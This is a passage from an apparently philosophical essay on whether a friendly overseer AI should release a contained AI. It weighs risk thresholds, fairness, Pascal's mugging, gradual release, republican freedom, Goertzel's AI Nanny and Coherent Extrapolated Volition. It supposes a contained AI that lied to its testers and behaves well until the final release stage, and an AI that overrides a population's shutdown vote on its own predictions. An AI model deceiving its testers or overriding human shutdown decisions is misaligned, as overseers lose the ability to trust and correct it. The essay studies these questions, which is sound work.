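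Fairness can also count in favour of releasing the AI. An overseer might have to choose between exposing one person to a 90 per cent chance of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a 1 per cent chance. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.9 rather than 1), but many people would find it unfair to put so much risk on one person. Detention likewise imposes a sure loss on one AI to spare many others a small risk. An overseer that cared about spreading burdens fairly would accept a somewhat higher *p*.

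### Risks that nobody may impose

On some moral views, people have a right not to be exposed to certain risks, no matter how much others would gain. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how high the chance of violating someone's rights must be before taking that chance is itself a violation. If any chance is enough, nobody may drive a car, and the overseer may not release any AI.

A cut-off would avoid this, but Nozick doubted there was a good place to put one. People who believe in rights usually think that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Since they set no minimum size for a harm that is certain, a minimum probability for a risk seems arbitrary. People may have a right against risk that others can sometimes override, but someone has to say when overriding it is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this remaining difficulty the "exemption problem".

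An overseer with no better rule could still adopt a cut-off, such as refusing every release with a *p* above one in a million. It would then refuse to release the AI at a *p* of 0.05 per cent, even though releasing it now is worth 4.5, and it would still refuse if *B* were a million. One reason to hesitate is that an ethics of risk must also respect the rights of whoever imposes the risk, as Steigleder (2012) argues in *Risk and Rights*. If the AI has a right to leave, the overseer must consider that right as well as the rights of the people the AI might harm.

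Another approach is to change what counts as a risk. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, distinguishes the probability of a harm from how abnormal events would have to be for it to happen. Two AIs could have the same small probability *p* of causing disaster even if one has lied before and might be lying again, while the other has a sound proof of safety and could become dangerous only if radiation damaged several backup stores in a particular way. An overseer that judged risk by what is normal might have to keep the first AI under oversight but could release the second.

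### Minds that exist only if the AI leaves

Some of the benefits and most of the harms may fall on minds that the AI would create. Suppose that 2 of the 5 units of benefit go to happy descendants, and 900 of the 1,000 units of harm fall on minds that wouldn't otherwise exist. If *p* is 1 per cent, the overseer's decision depends on whether it counts these minds.

Bostrom calls an approach "person-affecting" if it considers only existing people's interests. An overseer that took this approach would count a benefit of 3 and an expected harm of 1, so it would release the AI. On an impersonal view, which also counts possible future people, release is still worth −5. But this view would favour release if the AI was likely to create enough happy lives. If those lives raised *B* to 50, release would be worth 40.

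Other people think that the fact that someone would have a miserable life is a reason not to create them, but that the fact that someone would have a happy life is no reason to create them. An overseer that agreed would count a benefit of 3 and an expected harm of 10, so it would not release the AI, however many happy descendants the AI might have.

The person-affecting answer is hard to defend here. Anyone the AI tortured would by then be as real as anybody else, and the overseer by definition cares about the AI's descendants. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adopts the person-affecting approach for a limited purpose, leaving the impersonal one for later work and setting aside digital minds with moral status. On LessWrong, a critic objected that the paper's calculation assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems, and a reply defended it as one possible component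 of a more complex view. The calculation is useful for humans deciding about their own deaths, but it leaves out most of the people the overseer is worried about.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

A value of 1,000 for *H* may be far too low for an AI that could fill a star system with minds. If *H* is a trillion, *p* has to be below five in a trillion. The overseer might then have to keep even an AI with a valid proof of safety under oversight, because the overseer could hardly be that sure of the proof's assumptions about hardware and physics. If *H* has no upper limit, no *p* above zero is small enough.

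An AI could exploit the same arithmetic by promising to create an unimaginable number of happy lives if the overseer released it. Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging* explains the problem with such promises. In Donald Knuth's notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of powers containing 7.6 trillion threes. Adding one symbol makes the promise vastly larger without making it much more complicated, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. An overseer that strictly followed the simple rule might release an AI it knew to be a liar if the AI promised enough happy lives.

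Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that no theory deals comfortably with such cases. They imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, then a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each trade looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the man dies that night, because his chance of any extra life has fallen below one in 10²¹.

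Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it requires an agent to give up any sure benefit for any chance, however tiny, of a large enough one. A timid theory avoids this, but it sometimes permits the agent to refuse an enormously larger benefit because its probability is very slightly lower. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

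The same problem arises with suffering. A reckless overseer would keep the AI in certain misery for ever to avoid a tiny chance of vast enough suffering elsewhere. A timid overseer could release the AI once *p* was small enough, but it might also prefer a 1 per cent chance of torment across a galaxy to a 1.001 per cent chance of torment in one city. An overseer that rejected the third principle might prefer release to inspection and inspection to detention, but not release to detention. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are, if anything, especially strong against timidity about suffering, which makes it harder to justify release by disregarding the very worst outcomes.

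The overseer could reduce the problem by limiting how much matter and energy the AI takes with it, since that limits *H*. But the overseer would have to be almost certain that the limit would hold.

### When everyone will otherwise die

All these calculations assume that nobody dies if the AI stays. In Yudkowsky's lifeboat exception, everyone who stays dies. If those deaths count as −600 instead of 0, release is right when 5 − 1,000*p* is greater than −600, or when *p* is below 60.5 per cent.

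Bostrom's calculation about humans works the same way. He supposes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true if *x* is below about 97 per cent. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom says that launching superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette.

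Unlike that patient, the people the AI might harm will not die if it stays contained. They are more like healthy bystanders who have to undergo surgery for somebody else's benefit. A person who would refuse even a 1 per cent risk for another's benefit might reasonably accept a much larger one to escape certain death.

Even when the alternative is certain death, some risks are too great, because the AI might create something worse than death. If *H* is 100,000, the limit in the lifeboat case falls from 60.5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. Bostrom's simple calculation ignores how the years of life are shared. He notes that *x* could instead stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A launch certain to kill 96 per cent of humanity would then pass if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. His later models allow for diminishing benefits from a longer life, and he also considers giving priority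 to the worse off.

### Releasing it a little at a time

A partial release doesn't necessarily improve the balance of benefit and risk. If the overseer gives the AI a tenth of the freedom it wants and this also reduces the possible harm to a tenth, release is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is a smaller loss but still a loss. The overseer has to find freedoms that benefit the AI more than they endanger others. For example, some hours of privacy on a computer too small to simulate a person might be worth 2 to the AI and limit the possible harm to 50. With *p* at 1 per cent, this would be worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

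Hanemann warned that some conclusions about option value need modifying when a decision maker can choose among many levels of development instead of all or nothing. The overseer may therefore have good reason to postpone full release but still grant some smaller freedoms. A small step can also give the overseer information that it couldn't get by waiting. Before car makers introduced air bags on a large scale around 1990, engineers tested them in simulated crashes with dummies representing people of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women. The air bags still injured many people, mostly slightly, and engineers made them safer by studying real accidents.

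That method works when the early mistakes are small and the engineers can correct them. Gradual release could also expose a careless AI while the overseer could still stop it. A patient AI would behave well at every stage until the last. If four-fifths of dangerous AIs are careless, the rest are patient, and gradual release catches every careless one, it does as well as the inspection that misses a fifth. If it also reduces the value by 1, it is worth the same 1.96. If all dangerous AIs are patient, the risk at the last stage is still 1 per cent.

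Bostrom recommends a pause shortly before full deployment, when developers have the finished system to study. In his model, safety tests can identify a clearly terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The overseer may have to distinguish 0.4 per cent from 0.6 per cent, because in the example only the lower risk would justify release. Gradual release gives the overseer more time to find a better test, and gives the AI a better life in the meantime. But full release still requires a final step that the overseer can't reverse.

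## Can the overseer's influence ever fully end?

Suppose the overseer takes that final step, and the AI flies to its star with nobody following. Whether the AI has escaped the overseer's influence depends on what counts as influence. The overseer interferes with the AI whenever it blocks something the AI is trying to do. It has standing power over the AI if it could interfere at will, even if it never does. Its past choices, such as how much matter it gave the AI, may keep shaping the AI's descendants long after it has lost all power over them. It may also remain responsible for what they do.

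Interference is the easiest of these to end, because the overseer only has to stop. A monitor might travel with the AI for a thousand years and never interfere, if the AI never tried anything the monitor had to refuse. But the monitor could have stopped the AI at any time, and some philosophers think this power alone would make the AI unfree.

### Freedom at someone else's pleasure

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends this view, the republican theory of freedom. Luck (2024) explains it in *Freedom, AI and God* with Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it pleases. In Pettit's view, the horse isn't free, because the rider could pull the reins at any moment. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Power over someone is arbitrary in this sense if that person has no control over its use,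 so even a kind rider with excellent reasons has arbitrary power over the horse.

In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this theory to Friendly AI. Luck sets out his argument roughly as follows.

1. We should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us.
2. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us, however well it behaved.
3. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

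Sparrow argues that a superintelligence that interfered only for our own good would still dominate us, just as a benevolent dictator would. Asking what we want before it acts would not solve this, in his view, because a government that consults its citizens leaves them free only if they could ultimately overthrow it, and he doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. He also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Humans could not do this with a superintelligence because they would not be its equals.

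By this standard, an AI on escorted release is unfree even if its monitor never acts. Promising not to follow the AI wouldn't make it free either, because an overseer with a fast ship could break the promise. But if the AI settled at Alpha Centauri, the overseer would need decades to reach it, and would have much less power over it than a monitor on board would have. Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees, so distance might give the AI most of the freedom it wants.

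The overseer's power over the AI would end completely if the AI passed beyond the overseer's cosmic horizon or grew strong enough to resist. In both cases, the overseer would at the same moment lose the ability to protect the AI's victims.

Republican theorists usually prefer to keep the power but put it under the control of the people it affects. Citizens acting together can overthrow a government, though none of them could do it alone. The contained AI might accept an overseer that answered to its clients in the same way. But Jim Fehlinger thought the overseer must be able to defeat every conspiracy among its clients, and an overseer that powerful could also ignore their votes.

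### Should anyone want to be completely free?

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but questions whether this would be so bad. He points out that Sparrow's reasoning applies equally to God, who could interfere with anyone and whom nobody could overthrow. People who would like God to exist must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck suggests they reject the idea that we should want to be completely free.

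Luck compares two futures. In both, humans use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves, become decadent, and decide to destroy any alien civilisation that might one day threaten their luxury. In one, the superintelligence can't act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though its humans are less free. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as we can have while something could still stop us for the right reasons.

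Some people won't find the comparison with God persuasive. In a 2010 discussion on LessWrong, SarahC recalled a friend who had said, "If God existed, I would be his enemy", and asked whether someone could feel the same about an AI. But the two futures don't depend on religion, and they fit the overseer's situation closely because the aliens, like the minds that a released AI might create, are third parties who never agreed to bear any risk.

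Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power over their children that the children can't control, because removing it would cost the children intimacy and proper care. She wants parents to use the least dominating arrangement that still allows both. This comparison does less to justify the overseer's power. Parents' power exists mainly for the child's sake and fades as the child grows up, whereas the overseer holds power over the AI for other people's sake and has more reason to keep it as the AI grows.

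Luck says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the kind of agent that can dominate anyone. The overseer is friendly by definition, but the AI can't verify that. It has only a far more powerful agent's claim that it will interfere for the right reasons, and a tyrant would make the same claim.

Even if Luck is right, he has shown only that the overseer may keep its standing power, and the AI would still lack the freedom it asked for. Yudkowsky made the bolder claim that a certain kind of mind could hold unlimited power over people without threatening their freedom.

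### A mind as impartial as physical law

Gordon Worley complained that the Sysop would control his nanobots. He thought most problems in history had arisen because people tried to control resources that belonged to somebody else. He believed this had also damaged the people under control, since most of them could no longer work out what they would do if they were free. If he was right, having power over people can harm them even when nobody uses it.

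On the Extropians list in June 2002, Eugen Leitl objected mainly to how the Sysop would enforce its ethical rules, not to the rules themselves. He wrote that "absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil", whatever the Sysop's character.

Yudkowsky had published the outline of an answer six months earlier, in his exchange with Damien Broderick. He argued that people fear powerful minds because the only minds their ancestors met were products of evolution, and such minds often did want to push others around. People feel safe with Worley's own alternative to the Sysop, the "Unix Scenario", he said, because the system underneath everything follows fixed rules and isn't conscious. Yudkowsky thought they would be just as safe under a superintelligence that had no wish to push anyone around, because its motives could be as "solid and impartial as physical law".

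Yudkowsky made the same comparison when he replied to Leitl, asking whether the laws of physics are intrinsically evil. He saw no moral difference between making a gun fail when someone points it at him and threatening the gunman with life in prison, except that the first works better and doesn't involve retribution. Modern societies try to abolish slavery by law and partly fail, and he couldn't see why making slavery impossible would be worse. Blocking an act seemed fine to him, but he thought adjusting someone's mind so that they never planned the act would be "entirely evil".

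Part of this answer is convincing. Most decent people could not bring themselves to torture a child for fun, and Luck uses a similar example to show that someone can be incapable of certain desires and still be a real agent. If the overseer is equally incapable of bullying the AI, it seems odd to say that the overseer could do so whenever it liked. The AI may therefore have no reason to fear a mere change of mood in its overseer.

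But the overseer does want to interfere when it expects serious harm. Unlike gravity, it has to judge whether a simulated figure is conscious, whether a companion really consented and whether an experiment is too dangerous. The AI would depend on those judgements and could not overrule them. Yudkowsky's comparison therefore answers the worry about malice or whim, but not Pettit's objection to the lack of control.

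His comparison with prison also leaves out that people can break a law they think is unjust. In 1850 the US Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act to force the return of people who had escaped slavery by fleeing to free states, and many people hid them anyway. If the government had been able to make disobedience physically impossible, nobody could have escaped, so a method that could end slavery completely could also preserve it.

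Yudkowsky would reply that a Friendly AI learns the process by which people improve their moral views, rather than a fixed list of rules, so it would recognise a bad rule and drop it. He told Leitl that if absolute enforcement really was evil, a Friendly AI should be able to see the force of the argument. This may well be true of the overseer. But it means that only the overseer's own judgement can correct a bad rule, whereas people in a human society can also disobey, protest or revolt.

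Leitl's charge still seems too strong as he stated it. It is hard to believe that an unbreakable barrier against torturing trillions of people would be evil in itself. Absolute enforcement takes away everybody's valuable ability to resist a mistake, and that loss is worth accepting for some rules but not for others. That is a reason to keep the list of forbidden acts short. Even with a short list, the overseer would still have its power, and would have to give it up for that power to end.

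### An overseer that deletes itself

SarahC had started the 2010 discussion by asking whether the only friendly AI might be one that commits suicide. She argued that human morality developed among creatures of roughly equal ability, who can treat one another as fellow citizens, return favours and keep bargains. A far more powerful AI could not do these things with humans, just as a person who adores an ant farm can protect the ants but can't befriend an ant or keep a bargain with one. She wasn't sure of this, but she thought that anyone who wanted to build a Friendly AI should at least have an answer to the argument, as a political theorist should have an answer to anarchism.

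One respondent asked whether the AI could do one good deed before deleting itself, such as stopping a war or inventing cures for a few hundred diseases. This is a difficulty for the proposal, because anyone who allows one good deed needs a reason to forbid the next. Another respondent thought a Friendly AI would be unlikely to delete itself if humans needed protection from an unfriendly AI or another threat that only the Friendly AI could handle.

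Deleting the overseer in the opening case would also go much further than necessary. The AI wants the overseer to lose its power over one AI, but deletion would end its power to protect everybody as well. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a disaster each century is 10 per cent when nobody is on guard, and that the overseer reduces this to 1 per cent. Over ten centuries, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 per cent if the overseer stays and 65 per cent if it goes. The AI might be among the victims, because a new aggressor could follow it to its star.

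An overseer that deletes itself is making one more decision about other people's lives. It decides when to leave, who inherits its machines and what to tell people before it goes. Its absence can also affect them afterwards, just as swimmers may drown who might have lived if the lifeguard had stayed. Leaving may be the right choice, but the overseer is still responsible for making it.

The respondent who asked about the single good deed also asked why the AI couldn't reduce itself to human scale. A smaller overseer could still care about people and meet them as something closer to an equal. But if it gave away the rest of its computers, somebody else could use them to become a superintelligence, and if it destroyed them, somebody could build more, perhaps using what the overseer had taught people. Keeping everybody at human scale, including the former overseer, would require a guard more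 powerful than any of them.

### Handing over on a set date

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a guardian that is temporary by design. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance systems and control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its mission, help to abolish disease and scarcity, and avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals or quickly becoming more intelligent. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

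Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. He said the 200-year figure was fairly arbitrary and that he had no idea what would happen afterwards. The plan was meant to give people time to work that out. The abstract of his 2012 paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also allows for a nanny that never steps down and holds back greater intelligence forever.

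*Nanny AI*, an encyclopedia entry, reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making a nanny safe would require solving most of the problems involved in making a Friendly AI. This matters for humans who hope a nanny would be easier to build, but it doesn't affect the overseer, which is already Friendly.

A more serious problem for the overseer is that a handover only changes who has the power. Goertzel's nanny goes away, but the people it looked after then live under something even more intelligent. The contained AI would be in the same position as before, and would know less about the new overseer than about the old one. The old overseer would also have a large say in who replaced it, because it would have to let somebody build and test a mind more powerful than itself. A nanny exists to prevent that kind of technology, so it would need to decide which such projects to allow.

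Deciding when the overseer should step down is also difficult. If it has to leave on a fixed day, it must do so even if the only available successor is dangerous. If it may wait until a good successor is ready, it judges when that is, and could postpone the day forever without breaking its word. A long notice period would help people prepare, but it would not remove the choice between these two options.

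### Letting the people it watches decide

The overseer might let the people who live under it decide its future. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes an AI that would try to do this for humanity. In the paper's example, Fred wants a diamond and decides to take box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is in it. His "volition", meaning what he would want if he knew the facts, is to have box B, which contains the diamond.

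Yudkowsky's proposed AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act only where those wishes agreed. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular future, because mistakenly preventing something usually leaves more options open than mistakenly choosing a future.

Under this design, if humanity's extrapolated wishes were against having such an AI, it would replace itself with whatever people wanted instead or shut down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky also expected its role to shrink as people matured. Once their actual decisions agreed closely enough with their volitions, they could decide matters by direct vote.

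This improves on the 2001 exit, which depended on persuading the Sysop, because the reason to leave now comes from the residents' own values. But the AI still calculates what those values imply, and its calculation can outweigh what people say. If a whole population voted for a shutdown and the AI predicted that they would later be horrified by the result, it might act on its prediction instead of the vote. Yudkowsky thought that one human should never override another in this way once the other has heard the argument and still disagrees, because humans are too unreliable and too fond of meddling. He thought different precautions apply to an AI. A follower of Pettit would say that people don't control the AI if it can overrule their vote because of how it predicts they will react.

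It also matters whose wishes count at the start. Yudkowsky would begin with the humans alive at the time and let them decide whether to extend citizenship to others, such as chimpanzees. If the overseer followed this plan, the contained AI would have no say in its own release unless humans gave it one, and neither would any minds it later created. Beginning with every existing mind would be fairer to the AI, but would still leave out minds that don't exist yet.

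Yudkowsky admitted that he could not make the designers' influence vanish in this way. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", he wrote. An overseer also makes a decision when it hands control to its clients, to a successor or to nobody.

The overseer could try to soften the effect of its departure by leaving some protection behind. Yudkowsky suggested that a good future might have a small set of background rules that behave like laws of nature and that people can learn and predict. An overseer could establish a rule that makes torture impossible, then destroy its own ability to change the rule. It would then have no standing power, but nobody could correct a mistake in the rule. The overseer's last decisions become more permanent as it gives up more of its power to revise them.

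### How first choices shape later generations

A choice is locked in when later generations can no longer undo its effects. Whether this happens depends on how each generation passes on what it received. Say that an early decision makes a difference of size *d* to the first generation's goals, and that every generation passes on a fraction *r* of the difference it inherits. After *n* further generations the difference is

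*d* × *r*ⁿ.

If *r* is 0.9, only about half a per cent of the difference remains after 50 generations. If *r* is 1, all of it remains for ever. If *r* is 1.1, the difference grows more than a hundredfold in 50 generations, and a trivial accident at the start may end up mattering more than anything else about the descendants.

Biological families usually lose their ancestors' opinions fairly quickly, because children learn from many other people. An AI that protects its goals from drift has an *r* close to 1. Third parties are safest if the AI's descendants faithfully preserve its safeguards, but those descendants would also preserve whatever else the laboratory and the overseer had put into the AI, including their mistakes. If the descendants could change enough to lose those mistakes, they could also lose the safeguards.

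One reply to SarahC described how this might work. Once an AI had settled on a purpose, it would probably produce a great many other agents to carry it out. Some might be far more capable than others, and they might act without a central AI directing them, but the original purpose would still have determined everything they did.

Yudkowsky expected something less rigid, because his AI could rewrite its own method for working out what people want. But he thought the starting design might still determine where the rewriting ended. A ball released anywhere on one side of a ridge rolls to the bottom of the same valley, so only the side it starts on affects where it comes to rest. Similarly, Yudkowsky thought that different reasonable starting designs might settle into different stable designs, each the best by its own standards, although they might also all end up in much the same place.

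Yudkowsky advised designers not to begin with choices that nobody could reverse. If a designer gave every person an individual AI that served only that person's wishes, he argued, nobody could later change the rules for how those AIs dealt with one another, so the designer would have to get the rules right at the first attempt. People who start with a collective system can switch to an individual one, but they can't switch back. An overseer that gave every AI its own star and then withdrew would be making the irreversible choice.

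Fixing only prohibitions could still make a moral mistake permanent, although it looks safer because a ban on torture leaves room for almost every other way of life. Earlier generations have been wrong about what to prohibit. Yudkowsky asks how Americans of 1800 would have felt about the America of 2000. Some would have been appalled to see slavery abolished, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people. If they had been able to make their prohibitions permanent, their descendants would still be living under them. The overseer's moral judgement is presumably much better than theirs, but the people of 1800 also thought their judgement was good.

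No overseer could avoid having lasting effects. Yudkowsky noted that small things, such as a bird singing outside a programmer's window, might change the fate of humanity. He traced his own interest in volition to Greg Egan's *Diaspora*, but Egan didn't control what Yudkowsky did with the novel. Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction in his reply to Leitl, who had said that anybody who made an AI would own the result. Yudkowsky answered that being one of the causes of an AI's existence is not the same as setting a personal stamp on it. If any other competent group would have produced the same AI, its makers haven't put such a stamp on it.

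The overseer can aim to avoid imposing its own preferences on the AI. It could refrain from rewriting the AI's tastes to match the overseer's, and fix only the safeguards that third parties need. Its decision will still affect the AI's whole life at another star. Even if the AI later passes beyond the cosmic horizon, it will take with it whatever the overseer taught it. The AI might reasonably regard these remaining effects as it regards the laws of physics or the date of its creation, as part of the world it has to start from.

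### Does responsibility fade?

A parent is responsible for much of what a small child does, but for very little of what the same person does at forty. By then that person knows right from wrong, has learned from many other people and makes their own decisions. The AI's descendants may come to resemble the forty-year-old in these ways. If one of them knowingly builds a hell polis ten thousand years after the release, most of the blame belongs to that descendant.

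However, the descendant's guilt doesn't by itself excuse anyone else, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity. If a shopkeeper sells a gun to a customer who has just threatened to kill his brother, the customer is a murderer, but the shopkeeper is also to blame because he knew about the threat. Parents seldom have strong evidence that a child will become dangerous, whereas the overseer has studied the AI for years, knows that it lied to its testers and has estimated the probability of disaster.

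The comparison with parents is also weak over many generations. Someone who lived two thousand years ago may be an ancestor of millions of people, including many murderers, but nobody blames him for the murders. He could not have foreseen them, and about as many would have happened if he had never had children. But releasing an AI could fill an empty star system with minds that would not otherwise have existed, and the overseer would know this when it made the decision.

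A parole board may be a closer comparison. If a board examines a prisoner carefully, has good reason to release him and turns out to be wrong, it has helped to cause his next crime but need not be at fault. The overseer could defend a single release in the same way, but this defence is weaker for a policy of releasing many AIs. If the overseer releases a thousand AIs, each with an independent 0.4 per cent chance of causing a disaster, it should expect four disasters, and the chance of at least one is 98 per cent. It couldn't call the first disaster bad luck, because it would have accepted in advance that at least one was nearly certain.

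Duties that depend on power end when the power is lost, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The overseer therefore has no duty to rescue the AI's victims once it can no longer reach them. But it made rescue impossible by releasing the AI, so it would still have to be able to justify the release to them, even if it never learned that they existed. Similarly, a ship's captain who throws the lifeboats overboard can't save his passengers when the ship later sinks, but he would need to have had a good enough reason for doing so at the time.

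The overseer would still have this kind of responsibility if it kept the AI. It would have to justify every further century of custody to the AI, which would be close enough to ask why it was still being held.
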